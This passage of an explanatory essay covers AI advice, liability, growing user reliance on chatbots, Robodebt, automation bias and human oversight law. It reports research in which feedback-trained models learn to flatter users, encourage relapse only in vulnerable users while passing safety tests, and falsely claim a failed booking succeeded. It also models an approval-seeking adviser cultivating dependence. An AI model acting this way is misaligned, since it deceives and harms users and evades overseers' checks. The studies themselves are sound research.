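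But people who act on advice don't always meet these conditions. The man with bromism acted freely and deliberately but wasn't informed, because he didn't know he was eating poison. A person in a suicidal crisis may understand the act without being free in the relevant sense. A gunman who plans an attack will often meet every condition, so the defence is strongest in that case. For someone an AI has persuaded, much depends on whether its arguments were honest, and we have seen how badly people judge that.

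Even when someone chooses freely, a person who made the choice easier isn't always excused. A shop that sells a knife is harder to excuse if the customer has just said he plans to do harm with it. Chatbot companies often receive warnings of this kind because users type them in. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint over the death of Alice Carrier, 24, alleges that she expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times over 18 months. The 100 referrals in the Raine case suggest that ChatGPT was responding to the danger much as OpenAI intended, but they also make it harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

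When an AI advises millions of people, some harm is predictable even if nobody can identify the victims beforehand. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 22 of the 2,302 participants, about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful message if the researchers had not blocked it. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. At the trial's rate, about 3 million of them would receive such a message. The true figure could be very different, since the trial used a single older model and short conversations, and most of those messages might do no damage. But a company with that many users can be confident that some will follow bad advice, even though they are free to ignore it.

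Companies also encourage the reliance that leads people to follow advice. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Yet under OpenAI's terms for healthcare, quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, users should always verify its answers. A company that advertises its product as reliable has weak grounds for blaming people who rely on it, particularly if flattery draws them back, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found in a three-week experiment.

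### How the law treats human advisers

Wan's neurologist told The New York Times that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have amounted to malpractice. A doctor who gave that advice could have been liable without any control over her pills, even though she was free to ignore it or ask for a second opinion.

The same applies to advice about money. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after relying on a bank's reference for a client that later failed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people who give careless advice can owe damages to those who reasonably rely on it. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is a similar disclaimer. It may protect a business less after a death, since British law does not let a business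 use a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

Words can also be a crime. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, by phone and text message, to go through with suicide, even though she was not with him when he died.

Courts have been more lenient with publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. An American appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and that the law on defective products did not cover the ideas in it. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia in that one company supplies it to millions of strangers, but it is more like a doctor when it takes account of a patient's own symptoms and answers her follow-up questions.

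American courts have only begun to choose between these comparisons. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against another chatbot company, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned specific features of its design, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and the article suggests that this label could decide the cases against the company. That seems too strong, since several of the families also accuse OpenAI of negligence, and a company can be negligent in providing a service. If ChatGPT is treated as a service, those families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which a claim over a defective product does not always require.

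IBTimes UK reports that under OpenAI's public rules for its models, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. As part of their case, the Wan family's lawyers argue that the company could have made the medical limit just as firm, and that doing so would have prevented her death.

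## Can an adviser's influence grow beyond what it was given?

A person who can easily ignore a chatbot's advice today may find that harder after following it for a year. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places and never decided to give the assistant more influence.

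Adam Oberman of McGill University published a mathematical model of this process in August 2026. The AI in his model can only give advice, so it starts with no authority or access. He works out when such an adviser would do better by making people depend on it, and which safeguards would help.

### How reliance changes

Oberman divides a person's behaviour into two parts. A fraction ε of the time, the person does what the advice directs. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done without it. After each round of advice, the fraction changes:

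next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ measures how fast reliance fades. Suppose someone follows the advice 20% of the time, with δ at 0.02 and η at 0.05. Fading reduces the 20% to 19.6%, and the message adds 5% of the remaining 80%, or 4 points, which brings reliance to 23.6%. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), or about 71%. If it sends only messages that build no reliance, reliance slowly falls towards zero.

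When the people who set up the system decide what the adviser can do, they determine only its initial influence, because ε depends on the adviser's own messages.

### Why building reliance pays

The adviser in the model has one objective, which is to collect as much approval from the user as possible over time. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no dependence. Or it can send a slightly less useful message that does build dependence, perhaps by flattering the user, and lose an amount c of approval in that round. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so

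approval = approval for the message itself + α × ε

where α is the extra approval that reliance brings.

A message that builds reliance is therefore an investment. The adviser gives up c now and gets a little more approval in every later round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it values the later rounds, which the model expresses as a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, approval in the next round counts for 95% as much as approval now, approval in the round after that for about 90%, and so on. Building reliance pays only if the discount factor is above

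c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's main example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. The first message that builds reliance lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.1 in that round, but it also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the payoff in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains together are worth 0.19 today, nearly twice the loss. The gains equal the loss at a discount factor of about 0.909, and an adviser with a lower discount factor always gives the best answer.

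Each further message increases reliance by less, because less of the person's behaviour is still independent. Once reliance reaches about 0.47, which takes 64 messages starting from zero, the adviser would lose more than it gained by sending another, so it goes back to giving the best answers. Reliance doesn't fade in this example, so the person keeps doing what the adviser recommends about 47% of the time.

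More patient advisers build more reliance. With the other numbers unchanged, Oberman's formula gives the following results:

| Discount factor | Reliance at which the adviser stops building |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | never starts |
| 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The results are sensitive to fading reliance. If 5% of it faded each round, the threshold discount factor would rise to about 0.952, so an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would never start.

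This calculation doesn't require the adviser to feel anything or to value influence for its own sake. Some theorems about power-seeking rely on assumptions about which goals AI systems are likely to have, but Oberman doesn't need them because the single goal of approval is enough.

### Influence and harm

In each round of Oberman's example, a person chooses between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. Without the adviser, they would always choose the hard task. Both of the adviser's messages recommend the easy one, including the message Oberman calls maximally helpful. So a person who follows the advice 47% of the time does the task they value in only about 53% of rounds.

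But Oberman simply assumes that the advice is bad. The adviser earns approval for being relied on, and its objective gives it no reason to prefer the easy task. In the model, the adviser's influence grows because of its objective, but whether that influence does harm depends on the advice, which can be bad for all the reasons that a stated objective can differ from what people want.

Oberman also considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. This person loses nothing in practice. But Oberman's main measure of power is what someone can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says, and by that measure the person does lose power, because they could not resist if the recommendations changed. He then credits the adviser's benevolence in a separate term, which brings the overall loss to zero. That seems right to me if the question is whether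 anyone has been hurt so far. However, a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and people would trust the new model as they did the old one.

### Caps and resets

Oberman shows that an adviser's influence can keep growing even if it is tested before release to confirm that no single message can change behaviour very much, because a check of this kind can pass every message as influence grows. By definition, a message can't shift behaviour by more than the current ε, so a check that allows each message that much influence will never reject a message. This result depends on how he defines the check. One that compared today's reliance with reliance at launch would detect the growth, and enforcing a limit on that growth would amount to a cap, the first of his two stronger safeguards.

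A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. For example, a hospital could require doctors to decide a certain share of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. The cap limits how much control people can lose by relying on the adviser. Oberman's general guarantee is loose, though. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%, because small influences can accumulate over many rounds. A cap also usually leaves the adviser a reason to build reliance up to the limit.

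Resetting reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds can remove the incentive to build it. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round has 14 later rounds to produce gains. In the main example, those gains total 0.097, slightly less than the initial loss of 0.1. In a session of 16 rounds they total 0.102, so building reliance produces a net gain. The exact cut-off comes from invented numbers, but building reliance always needs time to make up for the initial loss. Even with resets, reliance can be high within a session if the user is already trusting or if a few messages build a strong rapport.

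Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but ε describes the person's habits. Deleting what a chatbot remembers about a driver won't make the driver start checking the directions again. Oberman allows for people who still rely on the adviser after a reset, but the 15-round result assumes that reliance returns to zero. Short sessions might still remove the incentive to build reliance if training gives the adviser credit only for approval within each session, since it would gain nothing from reliance that lasted into the next one.

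Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened. Suppose an adviser recommends the same irreversible mistake every round, such as resigning from a job with no way back, and a cap keeps reliance at 1%. After 200 rounds, the person has about an 87% chance of having made the mistake. Neither safeguard restores lost skills either, so the driver who has forgotten the roads would still be lost without the assistant. Oberman leaves the loss of skill out of his calculations but notes that it would make things worse. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, because a cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards context that people find useful.

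### What the equation leaves out

Oberman calls his equation "deliberately a caricature". It uses a single number for reliance, whereas a real person may follow an assistant's travel directions without thinking and ignore what it says about medicine. A cap on average reliance would not help much if the person relied on the assistant only for one dangerous subject.

A more serious problem is that reliance in the model doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. The driver stopped checking the directions because they were usually right, but in the equation the most helpful answer builds no reliance. In a more realistic model, good advice would build trust and obvious errors would reduce it. This could improve the adviser's incentives, since the adviser could gain influence by being right. But it could also make that influence more dangerous, because people might extend trust built on easy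 questions to questions where they can't spot a mistake.

The model also leaves out people who learn from advice, because in each round the person either obeys or does what they would have done anyway. A driver told to leave the motorway, for example, might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who uses advice this way can guarantee themselves an outcome at least as good as that of the person in the model, so his figures may overstate their loss. The exception is a person who always obeys, because they never get to act on what they have learned.

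η also can't be negative, so no message can make someone less dependent except by letting their reliance fade. But good teachers often make their students less dependent. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form, rather than fill it in, may not need to ask next year.

The adviser's incentive to build reliance depends mostly on the model's two assumptions about approval. If reliance brings no extra approval, the adviser has no reason to build it, however much weight it gives later rounds. If it does, and the message that builds reliance doesn't lower approval when it is sent, the adviser will send it as long as it gives later rounds any weight. Oberman assumes values for both quantities, but other researchers have studied what people actually approve of.

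### People prefer the flattering answer

Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test, described in the study's 2025 preprint, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models responded that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

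The published paper also reports three randomised experiments, with 2,405 participants in all. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a version that the researchers had made sycophantic, and half used one that was not. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

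Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers randomly assigned them to the two versions of the chatbot, the flattery probably caused these differences. This is good evidence that an adviser rewarded for approval has an incentive to flatter.

It also suggests that Oberman's example is too optimistic in assuming that the message that builds reliance is slightly less popular at first. That assumption is why an impatient adviser avoids the message and why 15-round sessions are safe. If flattery is more popular from the start, c is negative, so even an impatient adviser has an incentive to flatter, and shortening the sessions wouldn't remove it.

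However, the experiment does not show that reliance grew. Participants said they would be willing to return to the chatbot, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether they returned or became less likely to overrule it. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people.

### What a model learns from feedback

An incentive matters only if training responds to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested.

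In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

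Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with only 2% of users doing so. The rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use the users' descriptions to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2%. In these runs, the descriptions included hints that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the results held without such hints.

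Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original, since it behaved well with nearly everyone. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. After this filtering, the model in the booking task no longer lied about the booking, but discouraged people from making the trip instead.

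Because the researchers changed the training and then observed what the model did, these experiments show that the incentive affects the model's behavior. They don't measure how strong that effect is in real products, since an AI model played every user and the researchers designed the feedback. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of real people might give this kind of feedback.

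The experiments offer less support for Oberman's assumption that the adviser plans ahead. The conversations lasted one or two steps, and most of the harmful replies earned a good rating immediately. The closest case to planning ahead was a setting where the chatbot's advice changed what the user did, and the user's experience then affected later ratings. When the researchers trained over as many as 10 steps, the training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the shorter version. They see this as a weakness of their training method. They did not see any model accept lower ratings for many rounds to gain influence later.

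In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed, but the episode fits what happened in the simulations.

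### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use of the chatbot Claude, analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations. The researchers looked for cases where the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, and cases where users handed over their moral judgements or important personal decisions.

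Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In a typical example, a user suspected that people were following them, and the chatbot repeatedly confirmed the suspicion. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

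Some users let a chatbot decide a great deal for them. In one group of conversations, people asked it for romantic messages to send word for word and kept coming back for the next one, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first.

The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had turned into harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message the chatbot had written and then saying "it wasn't me". The true figures may be higher, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot. The ratings are also imprecise. Over 95% were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but many moderate cases could still have been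 rated mild or severe.

Some people defer to a chatbot a great deal, but we can't tell from these rates whether the chatbot caused this. People who were already isolated or in crisis may be more likely to hand over decisions. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, and moderate or severe cases of the three kinds were more common among vulnerable users.

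The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval, but it is only a correlation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, so approval may rise with reliance only until people notice that the advice has gone wrong. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

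Sharma and colleagues tested the incentive more directly with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a judgement or decision, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that took over from the user. This suggests that the scores used to train such assistants are safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, although they don't discourage dependence. The test examined one reply at a time, so it could not detect any reward for reliance that develops over months.

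Within a single conversation, users who handed over decisions usually did so at a steady rate, although the pattern escalated in a substantial number of cases. When the chatbot distorted a user's beliefs, the pattern usually escalated. The steady rate is mild evidence against the kind of fast growth Oberman describes, but his driver example takes place over a year, and the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

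Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The same people may have come to rely on Claude more, different people may have started using or rating it, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and record how often they overrule Claude's advice.

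## How do people hand authority to machines?

The driver in Oberman's example hands over only the choice of their own route. When a bank or government department comes to depend on a system's advice, other people bear most of the consequences and usually have no say in how much the organisation relies on it.

An organisation can grant a system authority formally, through a rule that lets the system's output take effect, as when a law allows a speed camera to issue fines. It can grant authority technically, by giving the system an account, a payment card or a software tool. People can also grant authority in practice, when they are free to refuse the system's recommendations but almost never do. Formal and technical grants usually leave a record, such as a contract or a list of user accounts, but a practical grant may not, so it can grow without anyone noticing.

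Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applications but requires a loan officer to make every decision. An officer can agree with the software in one click, but to disagree she has to write a paragraph explaining why. If she overrides a rejection and the borrower defaults, her manager will ask about it, but nobody asks about the good borrowers she turns away. Officers soon agree with the software 98% of the time. The manager reasonably concludes that they add little, so he halves the team and leaves each officer two minutes per application. The software now decides who gets a loan, although the bank's policy hasn't changed and nobody proposed giving the software that authority.

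### Australia's Robodebt scheme

A system with authority can do a great deal of harm with almost no intelligence. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a single arithmetic division to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

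Australians who receive income support have to declare what they earn, and by law each fortnight's payment depends on their actual income in that fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared these declarations with the annual incomes that employers reported to the tax office. Officers used the comparison as advice on which files to check. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year where the two differed most, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details.

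Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as proof unless the person could show otherwise. Its software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year:

assumed income per fortnight = income reported by the employer ÷ number of fortnights in the period

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. She correctly declares that she earns nothing in those months, so she owes the department nothing. The formula spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which puts A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to owe A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The department's 10% penalty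 brings the bill to A$6,435.

The formula works for people whose pay never varies. An expert who reported to the Commission explained on Austaxpolicy that it is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so employees left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. Many recipients had stopped claiming years earlier and might have moved, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% had made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt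 with. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's conclusion that the pilot had already indicated that, if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare department collected debts by taking money from people's current benefits or tax refunds, or by sending debt collectors. Software generated most of the notices ordering the tax office and banks to hand over money. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme*, automation also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove the debt, and made it harder for them to reach a case officer.

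People did decide some of this. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a paper that ministers received in February 2015 mentioned that new legislation would be needed. But the officials who drafted the proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and wrote, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change, so Cabinet approved the scheme without having to consider whether an average should count as proof of a debt.

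Staff, welfare organisations and journalists had pointed out the errors by early 2017, and members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging. It didn't stop until November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General had advised that averaging could not establish a debt without other evidence.

The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, a later minister, quoted the Commission's estimate that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had a net cost of about A$565 million. In 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* an agreement to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the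 illegal welfare debt* puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

The Commission also heard about people who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. RNZ (2023) reports at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* mentions two young men and quotes the Commission as "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind".

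Only the people who used the formula had a goal, which was to save money. This supports Thierry's view that executive control is what makes a machine dangerous, but it also shows how little the machine itself needs to contribute. The control didn't have to be lawful, either. The Federal Court declared in 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt, so the formula had never had valid legal authority. It still ran for more than three years because it had official approval and access to people's benefits and tax refunds, and most recipients couldn't prove it wrong.

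### Why people stop checking

In Robodebt, people saw the errors but couldn't get anyone to act on them. Often, though, nobody notices when an automated system makes a mistake. People tend to accept what the system recommends instead of looking for other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half of the students also had an automated aid that usually told them when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid was not perfect but the gauges were reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though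 the gauges contradicted it.

Experts also follow wrong advice from machines, though less often than other people do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
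|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done without one. Harder images may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The effect is smaller when we average over many kinds of medical software. In a 2012 systematic review, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from such software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

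Language models complicate this because they give reasons as well as a recommendation. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested this with management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They designed one task, a business problem, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without GPT-4 solved the problem 84% of the time, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it.

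Training in how to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from following its bad advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only sound advice. The drop was presumably larger on the three misleading cases alone, since the average also includes three cases with sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, and doctors may be more careful with a patient in front of them.

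All of these people had the power to refuse. The conservatory owner who can't size a beam has nothing to check the advice against, but the students had working gauges, and the radiologists had the X-ray and years of training.

Still, if a machine's recommendations are right 95% of the time and a person alone would be right 80% of the time, the person will usually do best by agreeing. This is part of why the machine's practical authority grows. But people who have got used to agreeing are badly prepared for the case where they shouldn't.

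### Does a human in the loop help?

Governments often respond to such worries by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology at the University of Michigan, examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit machines from making decisions alone, some require that officials be allowed to overrule the machine, and some require that the human's involvement be meaningful.

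Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argues that the policies make things worse by giving false reassurance. An agency can justify using a flawed system by pointing to the official who signs off on its decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

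Some simple arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can make a system's decisions less accurate. Assume that each decision has only two possible answers, so overriding a recommendation always changes a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Then oversight reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of good recommendations that she wrongly rejects. Take 1,000 recommendations of which 50 are wrong. If the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, she corrects 20. If she also rejects 3% of the 950 good ones, she adds about 28 new mistakes. To improve on the machine, she would have to wrongly reject fewer than about 2.1% of the good recommendations. If the machine improved until only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, she would have to reject fewer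 than 0.4%.

However, this counts every mistake as equally bad. A reviewer who wrongly rejects hundreds of ordinary climate policies but stops one plan to kill everybody has done her job very well. Human oversight is most likely to catch errors that are rare, enormous and obvious, and least likely to catch errors that only specialists could trace, such as the discount rate in Nordhaus's model.

Oversight helps in some ordinary cases. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report that a child is in danger. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers who took the calls were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had other information, including the family's records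 and what the caller had told them.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But when the person alone was better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Many of the experiments tested joint work rather than oversight, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, they suggest that oversight will become less useful as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, which is also when people will most want it.

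Green would instead examine the institution before it adopts the system. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then get a say before the agency could go ahead. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission similarly recommended that departments publish the rules their software applies, so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. A clerk approving each Robodebt notice would probably have found the division correct, because the mistake was in using the average as proof. Anyone who read the rule could have objected to that before the first letter went out.

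### When a score is already a decision

If an adviser can become the real decision-maker in practice, courts have to choose whether to go by who officially decides or by who actually does. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, faced this choice in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman, identified only as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the company to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, who made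 the decisions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which had implied in its argument that it never made such decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

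The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it.

After the ruling, a company may calculate such a score only if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards. If the company relies on consent or a contract, the person also has the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

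A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about what banks do. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders treated it as one factor among several. The CJEU did not give a percentage at which advice becomes a decision, and choosing one would be hard. A bank that follows the score 98% of the time may be accepting it without checking, or it may have checked every application and found the score nearly always right.

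Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much.

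Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

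Even then, Article 14 might not cover a European Robodebt. The Act lists systems that reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's averaging formula was such a rule. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so the SCHUFA judgment may offer more protection against crude formulas than a law written specifically for AI.

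### Why authority spreads

Some decisions have to be quick. When a shopper taps a card, the bank has perhaps a second to decide whether the payment is fraudulent, so it can't ask an employee. A person can still set the rules and review a sample of decisions afterwards, but the software has to be able to refuse a payment on its own.

In slower work, the pressure comes from cost. Genewein and colleagues argue that, on recent trends, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. They expect the tasks that still require people to become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate those too. One such task is checking the machine's work. Suppose a model assesses an insurance claim for 50 cents, and an employee on $40 an hour spends six minutes checking the result, which costs $4. The check is 89% of the total. Two years later, the model costs about 3 cents and the check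 is 99% of the total. An insurer that drops the check then spends less than a hundredth as much on processing each claim as a rival that keeps it. The rival will have to either charge more or persuade customers that the check is worth paying for.

Large companies are giving AI agents more of their work. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The extra delegation hasn't clearly raised profits, which suggests that expected savings and fear of falling behind drive it at least as much as results do.

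Individual users also delegate more with experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) analysed how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks permission for many of its actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with several hundred sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Instead of approving each step, they watched and stepped in when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their time, but it works only for mistakes they can see and reverse.

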